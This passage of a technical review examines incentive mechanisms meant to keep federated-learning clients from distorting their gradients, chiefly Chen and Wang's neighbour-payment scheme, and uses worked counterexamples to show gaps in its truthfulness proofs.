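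In Chen and Wang's version, agents pay their neighbours directly, without a server. Chen and Wang present it as the first scheme of this kind to combine approximate truthfulness, a balanced budget and convergence to the exact optimum. The budget balances, but the proofs of the other two properties have gaps, and an agent can exploit some of these gaps.

### Payments through a server

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies clients that learn together but compete in the same market. In the simplest case, each client sends a server its estimate of an unknown mean, and the server returns the average. Each client wants an accurate answer for itself and inaccurate answers for its rivals. It can get both by adding random noise to its message, because it knows what it added and can remove the effect from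 the average. Every client therefore wants to add more noise, so there is no equilibrium with a finite amount.

Under the proposed remedy, each client pays $C$ times the squared distance between its message and the average message. This payment is split equally among the other clients, so all payments sum to zero. With five clients, a client that adds noise with variance 1 to its message raises each rival's expected squared error by 1/25 and its own net payment by $15C/25$. If $C$ is above 1/15, the client loses more than it gains by adding noise, and honesty is an exact Nash equilibrium.

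Dorner and colleagues also propose a version without money, in which the server returns noisier answers to clients whose messages look suspicious. They found that their original theorem about this version was wrong while using a language model to formalise the paper in the proof checker Lean. The theorem failed because a client that ignores the server's answer loses nothing when the answer gets noisier, so it could add unlimited noise to its own messages. The corrected theorem assumes that every client gives the shared estimate at least some weight.

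For training over many rounds, the same penalties can keep the noise below any chosen level. But the proof only covers clients who add noise in amounts they choose before the run starts, not clients who amplify their gradients or react to what they see. The scheme's convergence proof also needs a bounded region that would have to grow with the length of the run.

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) mainly addresses amplification. The clients aren't rivals, but they have different data, and each wants the shared model to fit its own data. In each round, a client pays a fixed coefficient times the difference between the squared length of its gradient and the average squared length of the others'. If three clients send gradients of length 1, 1 and 2 and the coefficient is 1, the third pays $4 - 1 = 3$ and the other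 two receive 1.5 each.

Chakarov and colleagues prove that an agent can gain at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t\sqrt{\prod_{l=t+1}^{T} 2\bigl(1 - 2\gamma_l m + \gamma_l^2 H^2\bigr)}$$

by lying if the others are honest. Here $N$ is the number of clients, $\gamma_t$ is the step size, $\varepsilon$ is the distortion that the scheme tolerates in each round, and $L$ limits how fast a client's reward changes with the model. The constants $m$ and $H$ are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the clients' costs.

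If the step sizes shrink, as they do in the paper's convergence theorem, each factor in the product approaches 2, so the bound eventually doubles about every two rounds. The bound probably overstates the real gain, because later honest rounds tend to erase an early distortion, but it guarantees almost nothing about a long run.

The convergence theorem has a separate problem. It implies that the model approaches the group's optimum even if every client keeps distorting its gradients by up to $\varepsilon$. This is plausible for random noise, which averages out, but not for amplification. Even a steady 1% exaggeration moves the limit, as in the earlier mean-estimation example.

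Both schemes did well in experiments with neural networks, which the theorems don't cover. Chakarov and colleagues had one of three clients amplify its gradients. With a large enough payment coefficient, amplification made that client worse off in two tasks, recognising handwritten characters and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. In a third task, judging the sentiment of tweets, amplification hardly helped the client even without payments.

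### Noise instead of payments

Doing without payments avoids the budget problem. Chen, Egerstedt and Wang (2025), in *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization*, propose a scheme that needs neither payments nor a server. It adds random noise to the messages that agents exchange, so that one agent's false information has little effect on the others' decisions.

They illustrate the problem with two owners of electric cars. The first wants to charge after midnight, when she hopes electricity will be cheap. She understates her household's power use before midnight and overstates it afterwards. The algorithm then moves some of the second car's charging to before midnight, which lowers the price the first owner pays to charge her car.

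The noise hides most of this effect from the second car's schedule, so the first owner gains little. Her own schedule still depends on her report, which gives her a reason to report correctly. Standard *differential privacy*, which makes every result nearly independent of any one person's data, would remove that reason too.

Chen and colleagues prove that the gain from lying stays below a fixed limit however long the algorithm runs. But the noise also makes the final decision less accurate, so a designer has to trade accuracy for truthfulness.

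### Payments between neighbours

Chen and Wang's agents use distributed gradient descent, in which agent $i$'s update in round $t$ is

$$\theta_{i,t+1} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\theta_{j,t} - \lambda_t\bigl(a_{i,t}\,g_{i,t} + b_{i,t}\,\xi_{i,t}\bigr)$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ determine how much each neighbour counts, $\lambda_t$ is the step size and $g_{i,t}$ is the agent's gradient, estimated from a random batch of its data. An honest agent uses $a_{i,t} = 1$ and $b_{i,t} = 0$. A dishonest one may choose $a_{i,t} > 1$, which amplifies its gradient and pulls the model towards its own data. It may also add zero-mean random noise $\xi_{i,t}$, which might harm competitors. Chen and Wang rule out $a_{i,t} < 1$, since shrinking the gradient would reduce the agent's influence.

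After each round, neighbours compare how abruptly their parameters have changed course. The measure is the squared *second difference*,

$$\Delta_{i,t} = \lVert\theta_{i,t+1} - 2\theta_{i,t} + \theta_{i,t-1}\rVert^2$$

which is the squared change from the agent's previous step to its latest one. Agent $i$ pays its neighbour $j$

$$C_t\,(\Delta_{i,t} - \Delta_{j,t})$$

where $C_t$ is a payment coefficient fixed in advance. If the result is negative, $j$ pays $i$.

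Suppose an agent's single parameter goes from 5.0 to 4.6 to 4.4. Its steps are −0.4 and −0.2, so the second difference is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. If a neighbour's parameter goes from 4.0 to 4.1 to 4.3, its squared second difference is 0.01. With $C_t = 10$, the first agent pays the second 0.30.

The payments always sum to zero, because whatever one agent pays, a neighbour receives. Neighbours already exchange their parameters, so the payer and the receiver can both calculate the payment and check that they agree. They don't have to solve the problem again with each agent left out, as VCG payments would require.

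### Why a single lie doesn't pay

The proof compares what an agent can gain from a distortion with what it has to pay for it. Let $e$ be the typical size (the root mean square) of the distortion that an agent adds to its gradient in round $t$. The distortion moves the agent's next parameters by $\lambda_t e$. Chen and Wang show that the agent's final reward rises by at most

$$L_R\sqrt{6d_t}\,\lambda_t\,e$$

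where $L_R$ limits how fast rewards change with the final parameters, and $d_t$ allows for the disturbance growing by the end of the run. If the agent has $n$ neighbours, its payments rise by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,C_t\,\lambda_t^2\,e^2$$

apart from a small correction. The gain is proportional to $e$ and the payment to $e^2$, so a large enough distortion always loses money.

The designer then chooses how large a distortion can be before it stops paying. Suppose every agent has $n$ neighbours, and set

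$$C_t = \frac{4L_R\sqrt{6d_t}}{n\,\lambda_t\,\kappa_t\,\delta}$$

The payment exceeds the gain when $e$ is greater than $\kappa_t\delta/2$. The correction raises this limit to $\kappa_t\delta$. The small number $\delta$ sets the overall level of truthfulness, and the sequence $\kappa_t$ shrinks to zero, so the profitable distortions shrink too.

The step size $\lambda_t$ and $\kappa_t$ must shrink at compatible rates. Chen and Wang use $\lambda_t = \lambda_0/(t+1)^v$ and $\kappa_t = 1/(t+1)^r$, with $v$ between 1/2 and 2/3 and $r$ between $1-v$ and $v$. Since $v + r$ is greater than 1, the products $\lambda_t\kappa_t$ have a finite sum, which is the basis for the claim that an agent's total gain from lying stays finite. If $v = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$, for example, the sum is about $10.6\lambda_0$, and the largest profitable distortion falls to 1/100 of its original size after 10,000 rounds. The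 stated limit on the gain is proportional to $L_R\delta/(v+r-1)$, so a designer could make it as small as desired by reducing $\delta$.

Fading distortions also allow training to converge. If the agents' costs are strongly convex (their curvature stays above some positive minimum), the expected squared distance from the optimum after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $T^{-v}$. For general convex costs, the average excess cost shrinks in proportion to $T^{-(1-v)}$. With $v = 0.6$ and 10,000 rounds, these factors are about 0.004 and 0.025, ignoring constants.

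### Why the Groves theorem doesn't rule this out

Green and Laffont proved that only Groves payments can make an efficient mechanism dominant-strategy truthful. Chen and Wang's payments are not Groves payments, but they don't contradict the theorem, because it concerns exact truthfulness and Chen and Wang guarantee only that an agent gains little by lying. Their guarantee also holds only on average over the random batches of data, and only if the other agents are honest. They attribute this weaker guarantee to the absence of a centre.

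The restriction on how agents can lie matters even more. The proof that only Groves payments work relies on agents being able to imitate any other type, but Chen and Wang's agents can only amplify their gradients or add noise that averages to zero.

The five agents with private means of 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 should settle on an estimate of 4. If agent 1 claims that its mean is 15, it reports a gradient of $2(x - 15)$ instead of $2(x - 10)$, which is always lower by 10, and the estimate settles at 5. This is the simplest lie an agent could tell about its type, and the balanced Groves payments for such problems would deter it in a single round. Chen and Wang's theorems don't cover it, because it subtracts a constant from the gradient rather than amplifying it or adding noise.

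They argue that their action set is the broadest that could benefit an agent in general, and prove that sending false parameters to neighbours amounts to altering one's own gradient. But the altered gradient may fall outside that set.

### A steady lie is almost free

The limit on profitable distortions considers one lie in one round and counts only that round's payment. But the lie also affects the second differences in the next two rounds. In a ring of five agents who each give their own parameters a weight of 0.4 and each neighbour's a weight of 0.3, a distortion of size $e$ first shifts the liar's second difference by $\lambda_t e$. In the next round, it shifts the second difference by 1.6 times as much in the opposite direction, and in the round after that by 0.54 times as much in the original direction. (These figures ignore changes in the step size and in later gradients.)

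Leaving out the later payments usually doesn't change the conclusion about an isolated lie, because they add to the penalty. But if the agent repeats the lie in every round, the three shifts overlap and nearly cancel, since $1 - 1.6 + 0.54 = -0.06$. Second differences measure changes in an agent's behaviour, so a steady distortion barely affects them.

Agent 1 can exploit this by amplifying its gradients. Suppose agents can calculate their gradients exactly, which the theorems allow, and agent 1's reward is the negative of the distance between the estimate and agent 1's mean of 10. Agent 1 behaves honestly for a long time, then smoothly raises the multiplier on its gradients from 1 to 2 and keeps it there. The estimate moves from 4 to 5, so agent 1's reward rises by 1.

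Agent 1 can make the extra payment as small as it likes by spreading the change over more rounds. Over $\tau$ rounds, the second differences are of order $1/\tau^2$ and their squares of order $1/\tau^4$. The coefficient $C_t$ grows more slowly than $\tau^{4/3}$, so the total payment shrinks at least as fast as $\tau^{-5/3}$. Using ten times as many rounds therefore cuts the payment by a factor of more than 40.

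In a long enough run, agent 1 gains almost 1 however small the designer makes $\delta$. The stated limit on its gain shrinks to zero with $\delta$, so the limit is wrong in this case. The agents also converge to 5 instead of the optimum of 4. As in the earlier example of persistent lying, checking one round at a time misses the profitable strategy.

### When the group has many optima

To prove the finite gain for general convex costs, Chen and Wang also argue that if the group has several optimal outcomes, each agent's own cost is the same at all of them, so a lie that moves the group from one to another can't benefit anyone.

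Two agents with costs $f_1 = x$ and $f_2 = -x$ are a counterexample. Their total cost is zero everywhere, so every $x$ is optimal, but agent 1 wants $x$ to be as low as possible.

If agent 1 kept its distortions within $\kappa_t\delta$, the average would move by at most $\lambda_t\kappa_t\delta/2$ per round. Over an infinite run with $v = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$, these movements would total at most about $5.3\lambda_0\delta$. The gain would still be finite and small, so this error alone doesn't invalidate the theorem.

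But agent 1 has no reason to stay within that limit. If it doubles its gradient in every round, the average moves by $\lambda_t/2$ each time. With $\lambda_0 = 0.1$, agent 1 gains about 4.9 after 10,000 rounds and 31 after a million, and the gain grows without bound. Its total payment stays finite because its steps change so little from one round to the next. So with exact gradients, even the claim that the gain is finite fails for general convex costs.

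### Honest neighbours

The limit on profitable distortions also assumes that everyone else is honest, but the convergence theorem applies it to all agents at once. An agent whose neighbours are lying might profit from a larger distortion. This gap may be easier to close, because an agent's distortion affects only its own second difference in the current round, whatever its neighbours do. But Chen and Wang don't make that argument, and it wouldn't deal with steady lies.

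Their convergence proof shows only that training reaches the optimum at the stated rates if every agent's distortions fade at least as fast as $\kappa_t\delta$. The payments don't guarantee that strategic agents will limit their distortions this way.

### Who pays for noisy data?

In practice, agents estimate their gradients from random batches of data. Each batch brings new noise, so even an honest agent's steps differ between rounds. Chen and Wang's proof treats an honest agent's squared second difference as proportional to $\lambda_t^2\lambda_{t-1}^2$. That might be right if the agent reused the same batch, but with fresh batches it is proportional to $\lambda_t^2$ times the noise variance, a much larger quantity when the steps are small.

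This noise helps deter agents from amplifying their gradients, although the proof doesn't use this effect. An agent that doubles its gradient also doubles the noise in it, which quadruples the variance. It then has to pay its neighbours in every round, and over many rounds these payments outweigh anything it could gain from a better estimate.

The noise doesn't deter agent 1 from claiming a mean of 15. Subtracting 10 from every gradient doesn't change the noise, so once agent 1 has phased in the lie, it pays no more than an honest agent.

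An agent can even profit by contributing nothing. If agent 1 stops using its own data and copies its neighbours' average, it adds no noise, and its honest neighbours have to pay it. Chen and Wang argue that a rational agent wouldn't do this because its own model would get worse. But in this example the estimate only moves from 4 to 2.5, so agent 1 loses a fixed 1.5 while its income keeps growing.

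The table compares these strategies over a long run in which agent 1 phases in each change slowly and all the agents' data are equally noisy.

| Agent 1's behaviour | Estimate | Distance from its mean | Extra payment, exact gradients | Extra payment, noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 6 | None | None |
| Doubles its gradient | 5 | 5 | Almost none | Grows without limit |
| Claims a mean of 15 | 5 | 5 | Almost none | Almost none |
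| Sends no gradient | 2.5 | 7.5 | Almost none | Receives money, without limit |

Honest agents also pay each other if some have noisier data than others. Chen and Wang prove that an honest agent's payment per round approaches zero, but slowly, in proportion to $t^{-(v-r)}$. With the exponents they use in their experiments, 0.55 and 0.51, the payment is still at 69% of its initial level after 10,000 rounds. The total payment therefore grows almost in proportion to the length of the run. The mechanism doesn't guarantee individual rationality, so an agent with unusually noisy data might do better to train alone.

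Chen and Wang acknowledge part of this problem. A smaller $\delta$ requires a larger $C_t$, and they warn that the higher payments may discourage some agents from taking part. They also concede that agents who want to disrupt the training could collect money by sending very small gradients, and leave defences against such agents to future work.

### The experiments

Chen and Wang tested the mechanism on two tasks that Chakarov and colleagues had also used, recognising handwritten characters and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Five agents formed a ring with the weights given above, each exchanging parameters with its two neighbours. Two agents manipulated their gradients and three were honest. For the first task, the agents had different mixtures of about 818,000 images and used batches of 32.

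Without payments, the two manipulators gained by amplifying their gradients or adding noise, and stronger distortion brought larger gains. With a large enough payment coefficient, honesty became the best of the options tested. In another comparison, the manipulators chose whichever distortion worked best for them, which made the trained models less accurate, but the payments reduced the drop in accuracy.

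These results suggest that the payments can deter steady amplification in practice, at least with noisy gradients. They don't confirm the theorems, which assume convex costs, because neural networks don't have them. The experiments also used a different payment coefficient, which roughly doubles over the first 10,000 rounds, whereas the one in the theorems would grow about 17,000-fold with the same exponents, leaving aside the factor $d_t$. The manipulators could only amplify their gradients or add noise, so the experiments didn't test a constant push like agent 1's claim to have a mean of 15.
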